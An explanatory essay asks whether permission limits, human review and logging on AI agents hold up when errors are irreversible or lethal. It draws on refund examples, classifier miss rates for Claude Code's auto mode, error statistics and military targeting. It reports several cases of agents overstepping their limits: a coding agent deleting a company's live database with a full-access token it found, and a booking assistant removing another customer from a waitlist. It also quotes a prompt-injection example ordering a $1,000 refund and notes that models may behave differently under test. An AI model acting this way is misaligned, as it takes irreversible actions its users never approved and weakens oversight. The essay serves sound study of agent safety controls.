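# Do business controls on AI agents still work when errors are lethal?

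## What controls do companies put on AI agents, and what is an irreversible error?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to act in the world over several steps, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Each use of a tool, such as searching a database, sending an email, running a program or paying out money, is a tool call. Definitions of an agent vary somewhat. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, counts any AI system with tools for taking actions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses a narrower definition, in which the model must also direct the course of the work. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published for businesses by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists common features of agents, which plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple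 steps, towards a goal that a user sets. Anthropic describes agents as working in a loop, in which they plan, act, observe the result, adjust and repeat until they have finished or need a person.

Because of that loop, nobody writes out the agent's steps in advance. An auditor can read the fixed rules of an ordinary refund program, but an agent chooses each step based on the one before. Companies cannot inspect the whole course of action beforehand, so they put controls around the agent instead. Three controls recur across the guidance. Permission limits are rules, enforced by software or hardware, on what the agent may do without asking. Human review means that a person checks a proposed action before it takes effect. Logging means recording what the agent saw, proposed and did.

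### One refund under three controls

Refunds are a common example in this literature, and OpenAI uses them throughout its guide. Suppose a customer tells an online shop's AI agent that a $40 kettle arrived broken. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the returns policy and calls the payment tool to issue a refund.

The permission limit determines which accounts the agent can access and how much it can pay. A sensible shop would let it read only this customer's orders and send money only to the card that paid for the kettle. *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a post on a forum for builders of Shopify stores, proposes a hard cap at $200 or the value of the order. IMDA recommends building such limits into the system so that a forbidden call cannot go through, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a written instruction like "never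 refund more than $200". OpenAI gives the example of a customer message that orders the agent to ignore all previous instructions and refund $1,000. A cap in the payment tool would block that refund even if the agent tried to issue it.

Permission limits can be even stricter. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company among IMDA's case studies, runs its monthly payroll through an agent. Before each run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware checks every action against that cap. But a cap doesn't stop undeserved payments that fall below it. The $40 refund still goes out even if the kettle was never broken. A cap on each refund also doesn't stop a hundred wrong refunds of $40 each, which is presumably why the Shopify developer wants the agent to pause automatically after a streak of errors.

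A person reviews actions that exceed the agent's authority. Suppose the customer wants $600 back for a broken oven. The model can still determine that a refund is due, but OpenAI's approval mechanism for developers pauses the run until a person approves or rejects the tool call. A supervisor then reviews that specific payment using the facts of the case. IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short, state the risk plainly and, for high-risk actions, require the reviewer to write down a reason. It also advises them to have the system refuse the action if no reviewer can be reached.

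OpenAI recommends human oversight for large refunds, cancelled orders and payments until confidence in the agent's reliability grows. The Shopify developer also wants merchants to feel comfortable removing manual approvals. Human review in business is therefore partly temporary. Companies use it while they learn how far they can trust an agent, and they hope to need less of it later.

The log records the customer's message, the order the agent looked up, the amount it proposed, the name of the person who approved it and the outcome. Monitoring software can scan the log live and halt the agent if, for example, it tries to open an account outside its scope. An engineer reads the log after a failure to find the step that went wrong, and an auditor samples it at intervals. IMDA recommends that nobody be able to delete the record of a failure, but acknowledges that agents work at machine speed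 and produce far more entries than people can usefully read.

Each control therefore does a different job. A permission limit rules out a whole class of actions before the agent proposes any of them. Review intercepts a particular action that the limit would have allowed. A log helps the shop detect and repair errors, mostly after the money has moved. Software that reads the log live can stop the agent halfway, which makes logging more like review. But if nobody opens the log until Monday, the shop can only discover and correct a mistaken refund that went out on Friday.

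Correcting an error depends on rollback, the ability to restore the earlier state, which is seldom listed among the controls. IMDA's diagram of an agent's components includes access controls, filters, human approvals and logging, but not rollback. Yet the $200 limit, the supervisor's approval and the log all depend on it. The shop can accept a $200 limit because it can correct a wrong credit, and the supervisor can approve a payment in half a minute for the same reason. The log is worth keeping because it shows which state to restore.

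Dayos, a software company in the same collection of cases, shows most clearly how much companies rely on rollback. It handed its internal IT requests to an agent. No engineer takes part in password resets and access requests, which make up about 60 percent of the total, but a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. According to the case study, leaving an error in place that long is acceptable because every action in this group is reversible, so a correction leaves no lasting damage.

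### What "irreversible" covers

Some errors can be undone. An agent that books a meeting for the wrong hour can reschedule it, and a shop can cancel store credit issued by mistake if the customer has not yet spent it.

Other actions cannot be undone, but someone can make up for the harm. A company cannot take back an email sent to the wrong customer, but it can apologise or pay compensation. If an agent wrongly tells a buyer that an oven is out of stock, the buyer shops elsewhere, but the owner can measure the lost sale in money and recover it from other sales. IMDA adds that a database change may be hard to reverse because of what it triggers outside the database, such as a contract or a sale. From here on, an irreversible action means any action that cannot be undone, whether or not someone can make up for its harm.

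Harm is irreparable when it can be neither undone nor made up for, and death is the clearest example. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a US cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, on February 28, 2026, killing over 170 people, most of them children. Officials said the likely cause was human error, because intelligence maps did not show that a former military building had become a school. It is unclear whether AI played any part, but the harm is irreparable whatever the cause, because correcting the maps and paying the families would not bring back the dead.

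Business guidance uses "irreversible" almost entirely for losses that can be compensated. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. IMDA lists permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. These actions are irreversible, but a company that follows the usual advice and sends every irreversible action to a person for approval treats a misdirected email and a death alike. IMDA separately asks for human approval of final decisions in high-risk fields such as healthcare, and it mentions that a wrong medical appointment may affect a patient's health. It does not set out a different kind of control for harm that nobody can repair.

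An error's severity is separate from its irreversibility. A reminder email with the wrong room number is irreversible but trivial. Suppose instead that the refund agent misreads a decimal point overnight and credits customers' store accounts with more than the shop earns in a year. The shop is ruined if the credits stand, but if an accountant finds them at six in the morning, before anyone has spent them, one correction removes them all. By noon, with goods on their way to customers, the error would be only partly reversible. Whether an error can be undone therefore depends on how soon somebody notices it as well as on the action itself.

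Before deploying its agent, Dayos scored each type of request separately on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers. The agent handles requests alone if they are low in severity and fully reversible. If they are moderately severe and partly reversible, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent does not touch requests that combine high severity with limited reversibility. Severity and irreversibility rise together across these tiers, as they probably do in most IT departments, so IMDA's account of the case offers no guidance on actions that are severe but reversible, or minor but irreversible.

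### The person's place, and two ways a check can fail

A person can oversee an agent in two ways. A person "in the loop" must approve each action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" can stop the system but doesn't have to approve what it does. Anthropic observed that programmers new to its coding agent tend to approve each action, while experienced ones let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong.

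IMDA has a finer scale with four grades:

- a person approves every action;
- a person approves significant steps and can take over at any time;
- a person approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount;
- a person merely observes, perhaps through an audit afterwards.

One agent can sit at several points on this scale at once. The supervisor in the example is in the loop for the $600 oven. For the $40 kettle, she is on the loop if she watches the payments as they happen and can halt them, but neither in nor on the loop if she reads about them the following week. In *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, asks whether control is meaningful when a person supervises a fleet of drones but cannot intervene in real time. By the definition used here, that person is not on the loop because they cannot stop the action.

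Any check makes two kinds of error. Its miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of wrong or dangerous actions that it lets through. Its false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks or flags. Suppose 1,000 proposed refunds reach the supervisor in a month and 50 of them are wrong. If she approves 10 of those 50, her miss rate is 20 percent. If she also blocks 95 of the 950 sound ones, her false-alarm rate is 10 percent. The 10 bad refunds she approved are only 1 percent of all the refunds she saw, so reporting that figure instead of the miss rate would make the check look far safer. She usually can't lower both rates by being stricter, because she would stop more bad refunds but also turn away more honest customers.

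Automation bias and alert fatigue both raise the human miss rate. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume all is well when it raises no warning, without checking enough. IMDA expects this bias to worsen as agents improve, because people are most likely to over-trust a system that has been reliable. Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings or approval requests after seeing many that did not matter.

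Companies already design against alert fatigue. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, can read files without approval but needs permission to edit them, and one permission lasts for the whole session. IMDA also suggests measuring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how fast they answer. A low rate or quick replies may mean that reviewers have stopped looking, but may equally mean that the agent was right. To tell which, a company has to plant errors or check the outcomes later, both of which are easy in the refund shop.

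### From refunds to targets

These definitions matter beyond business because AI models sold to companies are also used in military and medical work. Claude, which companies use to write code and answer customers, went onto classified US networks after a partnership with the software firm Palantir in November 2024, and came to power the language functions of the Pentagon's main targeting platform, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts. With the combined system, Klare writes, commanders can generate lists of targets and rank them by importance. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon planned to leave Anthropic's models. It still relies on commercial developers, however, and CSIS notes that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have all agreed to supply classified networks. The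 Pentagon has also begun to field agents that give commanders options within seconds, though they do not select or strike targets autonomously, as the Department of War stated in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. In medicine, Anthropic found agents that retrieve patients' records, one step away from deciding treatment, although it could not rule out that some of this activity was simulated.

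A targeting system can have the same kinds of controls as the refund shop: limits on what the software may do, an officer who approves each strike and a record of who saw what. But the shop's spending limit, quick approvals and fortnightly audits all relied on its ability to take the money back later, and a lethal strike can't be reversed. Do permission limits, human review and logs still protect anyone when an agent's error can kill?

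## What has business use shown about these controls?

Companies have run agents under these controls for long enough to publish some figures, but few of the figures show whether the controls work. Wide adoption of a control proves little, and so does a year with few losses, because a shop whose agent seldom proposes a bad refund will lose little money even if the supervisor approves everything. To validate a control, someone has to test it on both wrong and sound actions and count how many of each it stops. The test actions should resemble those the control will handle in use. The miss rate must also be tolerable given the harm a miss would do, so validating a check for a shop's refunds doesn't validate it for a hospital or an air force.

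### A million tool calls

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. Researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other firms use to build products on Claude. Privacy rules barred the researchers from reading the calls, so Claude rated each one in context for risk, independence, safeguards and human involvement. By Claude's ratings, about 80 percent of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. A person seemed to be involved in 73 percent of the calls, and 0.8 percent seemed irreversible.

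These ratings record whether a safeguard existed, not whether it caught anything. An agent that needs approval counts as safeguarded even if the person approving never reads the request. The figure for human involvement is also an upper bound. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, for instance when the agent was analysing a message a person had written. However, customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

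The 0.8 percent figure, about 8,000 calls in the sample, needs the most careful interpretation. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, and a company can usually make up for a mistake in one. The figure also reflects the work the agents were doing. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their files, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

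Counting by tool call further lowers the share of irreversible actions. If an agent edits a file 199 times and then emails a customer, only 0.5 percent of its 200 calls are irreversible, even though the job ended in an action that nobody could undo. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents jobs with many calls.

Some calls came closer to physical danger. On a risk scale from 1 to 10, agents moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8, and agents responding to fire emergencies averaged 3.6. Some of these calls may have been simulations, and Anthropic left out groups of tasks that only a few customers perform, so a rare and lethal use might not appear. The study is good evidence that most business agents do low-risk, reversible work. Their controls have therefore had few chances to fail badly, so the study is weak evidence about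 how well those controls work.

### From approving to watching

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the rate had passed 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds long), compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions.

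Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to actively monitoring them. It therefore argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, since that would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would prefer that regulators ask whether a person is in a position to monitor the agent and step in.

The same figures are compatible with growing complacency. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so she has little need to interrupt. Once she turns on automatic approval, she can stop a bad action only by interrupting, so she may interrupt more often while stopping fewer errors overall. Many interruptions had nothing to do with danger. In 32 percent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had enough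 help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves.

A fall in human intervention would be just as hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The study did not count the harmful actions users missed, so it cannot show whether they had become less watchful. The demand on users' attention is also growing. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

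Even if the optimistic interpretation is right, it may hold only for programming, where people can test code before releasing it. Anthropic expects the shift from approving each step to watching to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. Supervision also decreases as tasks get more complex, partly because approving every step of a long job is impractical. On the public API, a person seemed to be involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones.

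### Replacing the approval prompt

In 2026 Anthropic let Claude Code users hand approvals to a model. Users had been accepting 93 percent of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company said approval fatigue had made them less attentive.

The 93 percent acceptance rate could come from either attentive or inattentive reviewers. Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times and 70 of the proposed actions are wrong. A perfect reviewer refuses those 70 and accepts the other 930, for a miss rate of zero. A reviewer who refuses 70 requests at random without reading them also accepts 93 percent, but on average lets through about 65 of the 70 wrong actions, a miss rate of 93 percent. Anthropic published no miss rate for its human reviewers.

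The new system, called auto mode, has the model check only some actions. Claude Code lets file reads and searches skip this check because they change nothing. It also allows edits to files within the project, since the user can inspect and reverse them through version control, which stores earlier versions. Narrow kinds of command that the user has approved in advance go ahead too, but Claude Code suspends broad approvals, such as permission to run any command, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the check.

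Everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action. The classifier first makes a quick decision, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the agent proceeds. Otherwise, the classifier considers the same material again, reasoning step by step, and either confirms the block or lifts it.

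At both stages, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions, and a separate filter screens those contents before the agent reads them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user for input.

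Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions | False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 19 of every 20 false alarms, but it more than doubles the miss rate on real overreaching actions. That trade-off is reasonable for a programmer who would otherwise face constant interruptions and can repair most mistakes. Where a miss does far more harm than a delay, a company might prefer to use only the first stage and accept that it will block about one in twelve ordinary actions.

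The 17 percent corresponds to about nine misses out of 52. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from very roughly 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic also took the cases only from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes overreach that nobody noticed. The synthetic set gives a narrower range, about 4 to 7 percent, but it covers only one type of harm. Measuring very rare failures would take much larger tests.

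Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) without intending it to overwrite the project's shared history, but the classifier could treat the request as permission for both. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording that did more good than harm.

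Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks. It says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reads every request carefully, and that it should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. That advice is sensible, but it assumes that careful people would miss fewer than 17 percent of such actions, and Anthropic did not give human reviewers the same test.

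Cursor, which makes a popular code editor with a built-in agent, has published figures on a similar classifier in Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Unlike Anthropic's, this classifier can open files, for example to see what a script would do before the agent runs it. It blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7 percent of chats. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen around 40 percent of actions blocked.

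Cursor tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled actions from its developers' sessions and on invented cases in which an agent might read secrets or touch live customer data. Its engineers also repeated cases to find any that the classifier allowed on some runs and blocked on others. Cursor could have calculated a miss rate from these tests, but Gomes and McPeak do not give one. Their figures show that the system seldom interrupts its users, but the same would be true of a system that missed many of the actions it should have blocked.

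### A deleted database

In late April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The founder, Jeremy Crane, wrote in a widely read post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, that a single call deleted the database and the backups stored with it.

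PocketOS kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token, a kind of stored password, on the user's machine. The token gave access to the entire account, although Railway also offered tokens for a single project. The agent used it to order the deletion with one call to an older programming interface, which carried out the order at once. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds. Crane complained in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that the interface did not ask anyone to confirm.

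So the permission limit was far too wide, and nobody reviewed the action. A record of the command survived, which Abdelwahab could print afterwards, but it did not restore the data. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway at first indicated it could not recover the database or any backups. Railway restored the data within days. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable but had not destroyed every copy. Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of a fire or hardware failure. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface and to the backups.

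Another Railway customer asked for the same rescue after a command erased the bookings, customer details and financial records of a children's science education business. The request, posted by docrocket-mad on the company's help forum as *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, does not mention an AI agent. A reply explained that PocketOS had lost a whole storage volume, of which Railway had a snapshot. This command had run inside a database and left the volume intact, so Railway could not reverse it unless the customer had made backups. The owner was left trying to reconstruct the records from the database's internal log.

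The two businesses suffered similar losses, but only one was a type the provider had prepared to reverse. PocketOS recovered because a copy of its data survived the agent's command.

### What official guidance allows

On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber security agency, announced joint guidance on agents with the National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in defence and critical infrastructure, where they support mission-critical work. Some tasks in those sectors are low-risk, such as routine paperwork, but the agencies offer no separate controls for the rest.

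Many of their recommendations would have helped PocketOS. They would give each agent only the access its task needs, with temporary credentials for high-impact actions. A person should approve actions that could do serious harm if wrong or are hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need that approval. For high-stakes actions, they recommend agreement among several agents as well as human approval. An agent should not be able to alter its own logs, and it should stop and ask when uncertain.

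The agencies also warn that current evaluations of agents can give different results after small changes in wording and capture only part of real working conditions, which in their view makes reliable validation nearly impossible. Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Until methods improve, the agencies want organisations to expect surprises and to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. The restriction to low-risk tasks follows, because if nobody can establish how often a control fails, an organisation should use it only where failure would do little harm. The restriction may be temporary, since the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised in July that organisations begin with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy.

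It can be difficult to tell which tasks are low-risk. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that had been booking gym classes for its user, a task few people would call dangerous. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The user had approved the goal but not these actions. Restricting agents to low-risk tasks therefore protects people only if permission limits also restrict what the agents can do to complete them.

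Singapore's government launched a more permissive framework from IMDA in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA revised it in May. The framework does not confine agents to low-risk work. Under it, a company estimates how likely an error is and how much damage it would do, considering how well the field tolerates mistakes and whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions. The company then limits the agent's access and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. IMDA adds that some tasks are unsuitable for agents and that constant human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale.

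Two of IMDA's cases involve more sensitive work. At Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos on where a client's wealth came from, but staff check the drafts and make the decisions. At the recruitment company X0PA, agents score and rank job applicants, while recruiters and hiring managers control the shortlist and the final choice. Both companies rely on people to catch the agents' mistakes, but IMDA does not report how often those people miss them.

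An organisation following the six agencies' advice would not give an agent a lethal task, because no such task is low-risk. IMDA does not discuss weapons, but its method has no fixed upper limit on severity. An organisation could apply the method to a lethal use if it put a person at the final checkpoint and accepted the remaining risk. It would then have to estimate how many fatal errors that person would miss, and none of the business figures published so far provides that estimate.

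## How does irreversibility change the arithmetic of oversight?

The harm that an agent's errors leave behind is roughly the product of five quantities:

lasting harm = actions × error rate × miss rate × share not repaired × harm per error

The error rate is the share of the agent's proposed actions that are wrong, and the miss rate is the share of those wrong actions that the review fails to catch. The share not repaired covers errors that nobody undoes or makes good afterwards.

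Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 1 percent of them are wrong. If review misses 17 percent of those 100 errors, the rate at which Anthropic's approval classifier missed real overreach in a test, 17 errors take effect. A company that can undo 95 percent of its errors is left with 0.85 of an error on average. If the errors are irreversible, all 17 remain. The agent and the review are equally accurate in both cases, so the twentyfold difference comes entirely from whether errors can be undone after review. These figures are only illustrative, because the 1 percent and 95 percent are assumptions and Anthropic measured the 17 percent on programming work.

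In the refund shop, 17 wrong payments of $40 come to $680, and repair cuts that loss by a factor of 20, to $34. If each error kills one person, 17 people die, and repair is impossible. To get the same reduction before the harm occurs, the operator could cut the miss rate from 17 percent to 0.85 percent or the agent's error rate from 1 percent to 0.05 percent. The operator could also limit the agent to 500 actions instead of 10,000, which is the only one of these changes that is easy to verify.

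The result of 17 errors is an average, and all 17 could occur at once. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, proposes charging each agent action for the loss that would remain after recovery, and warns that a single trigger can cause many agents to take the same damaging action at the same time.

The share of errors that will go unrepaired is also hard to know in advance. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) ran experiments with files, databases and browsers and found that recovery depended on whether someone had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since. They also rated how reversible agents' tools are, and their draft ratings differed from the tools' own labels for 118 of 481 tools.

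### What testing can show

When errors cannot be repaired, safety depends on the error rate and the miss rate, so an operator needs good evidence that both are low. Even a test with no failures proves less than people tend to assume. If a check fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might otherwise take a run of successful operations as proof of safety.

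Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Even if Anthropic's classifier had caught all 52 overreaching actions in its test, the upper bound on its miss rate would have been about 6 percent.

Only wrong actions count as trials when measuring the review's miss rate. An agent that errs 1 percent of the time would have to propose 3 million actions to produce 30,000 wrong ones. Testers can plant errors instead, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. It takes less work to test the agent and the review together and count the wrong actions that get past both. Then 30,000 ordinary cases are enough to bound the combined rate, but only at one wrong action taking effect in every 10,000.

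The trials must also be run under the conditions in which the system will be used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the same software can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to the next. The trials must be independent as well, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that repeated attempts at a single task are not. It adds that a reported failure rate of 0 percent puts no upper limit on the true rate unless the developer also reports the number of trials.

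Changing the software undermines the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini write that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program seems to be running it for a long time without a failure. A company that replaces the model behind its agent every few months would have to repeat much of its testing each time. Testing may also miss some kinds of failure entirely. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) found that, in records of AI agents' behaviour, the probability of an unseen kind of failure fell only slowly, from about 0.15 to below 0.1.

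Aviation engineers met the same problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years. Finding and fixing bugs doesn't help enough. Extrapolating from one program's record of repairs, Butler and Finelli estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before it was reliable enough, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

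Few people would demand a failure rate of one in a billion from a system that recommends military targets, and Butler and Finelli allow that a slow system needs far less testing if testers can run it much faster than real time. Flight controls, by contrast, take ten or more inputs a second, so a tiny failure rate per input adds up quickly. An agent that proposes a few strikes a day is slow in this sense, and a computer could easily run it through 30,000 cases. But someone must also determine whether each answer was right, which Butler and Finelli note often takes much longer than running the program. To check 30,000 proposed strikes, someone would have to know what was really in each building.

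According to Littlewood and Strigini, if an observer knows only that a system has run for some period without failing, the odds are even that it will run for another period of the same length without failing. By itself, a year without a wrongful strike would justify expecting only an even chance of a second such year, and only if someone would have noticed a mistake.

The record is rarely the only evidence. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a simple design, experience with similar systems and mathematical proof can all add confidence, though not enough for the highest requirements. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn against using an upper bound as an estimate. If one check has passed 300 trials and another 3,000, putting the upper bound of 3/n into the formula makes the first look ten times as dangerous, when it may only be less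 tested. They prefer to state what is already believed about the failure rate and combine it with the trial results. That is good advice for a surgical technique with a long history, but an AI agent in a new lethal role has little history, so the answer would depend mostly on the starting belief.

Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidance dealt with the problem by never letting plant designers assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed to be safer than that, it had to rely on separate, redundant safety mechanisms.

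### Why a second check adds less than it seems

Adding a check is also the natural response to a review that misses too much. If two checks each miss 20 percent of wrong actions and fail independently, together they miss 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent. If both rely on the same bad record, they may miss the full 20 percent. The outdated maps that officials blamed for the strike on the Minab school would mislead every reviewer who relied on them.

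Two checks can miss the same errors even when they share no records, because some errors are harder to see than others. Imagine 100 wrong actions, of which 80 are easy to recognise and 20 are hard. Each check misses 5 percent of the easy ones and 80 percent of the hard ones, or 20 actions in all. Even if the checks work entirely separately, both will miss about 13 of the 100, nearly all of them hard cases. Multiplying the two overall miss rates of 20 percent would give only 4.

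Littlewood and Strigini give this as one reason why separately written programs fail together. In the best-known experiment, described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level. Littlewood and Strigini say that using different versions still helps, but much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest.

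AI checkers have the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two answers was better. Ten judges built from five openly available models provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, the same as between the two imaginary checks above. Comparing answers is a different task from spotting a dangerous action, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, the six cyber agencies recommend agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions, and these results are a reason not to count that agreement as several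 separate confirmations.

Researchers disagree on whether buying models from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference on their main test. Combining strong models with weaker ones did give more independent evidence. But the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models, because the weaker models made more mistakes.

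A person may be a better check on a model than a second model is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which tested older models on forecasting questions, measured an average error correlation of 0.77 between models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These figures don't show how much a human reviewer's errors overlap with an agent's, because the paper didn't compare people with models. A reviewer who reads the agent's conclusion first may also adopt its mistake.

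Testing each check separately can't show whether they fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine two programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure were once in 10 million hours, an engineer could watch both for a century, see no joint failure and wrongly conclude that they were independent. The only direct evidence comes from testing the whole chain on the same cases, which is again subject to the 3/n bound.

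Extra checks also block more acceptable actions. If either of two independent checks can stop an action, and each wrongly stops 10 percent of acceptable actions, together they stop 19 percent. A second check is therefore most useful when it draws on different facts, such as a new photograph of the building instead of another look at the map.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have worked out when it is worth delaying a decision to get more information. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in an article the same year, studied irreversible decisions such as clearing a forest. An owner who waits can still clear the forest later, but one who clears it now can't restore it next year after learning that it was worth more standing. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the average value of clearing with the average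 value of preserving. It leaves out the benefit of choosing later with better information, which economists call option value, or quasi-option value.

A strike has the same structure. Suppose a commander thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a building is a weapons store and a 20 percent chance that families live there. Destroying a store gains 10 units and hitting the families loses 30. (The units are arbitrary, and many people would object to putting deaths on such a scale.) Striking now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 units on average. Never striking is worth 0, so striking now is the better of the two. But if a drone could identify the building within the hour, the commander could wait and strike only if it is a store. That plan is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8 units on average, which is 6 more than striking now.

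*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows in a two-period model that this difference can never be negative. The ordinary sum averages each option's outcomes and picks the option with the better average. Waiting lets the decision-maker learn the facts before choosing, which on average is at least as good. The result does not depend on disliking risk, so a risk-neutral decision-maker would also wait.

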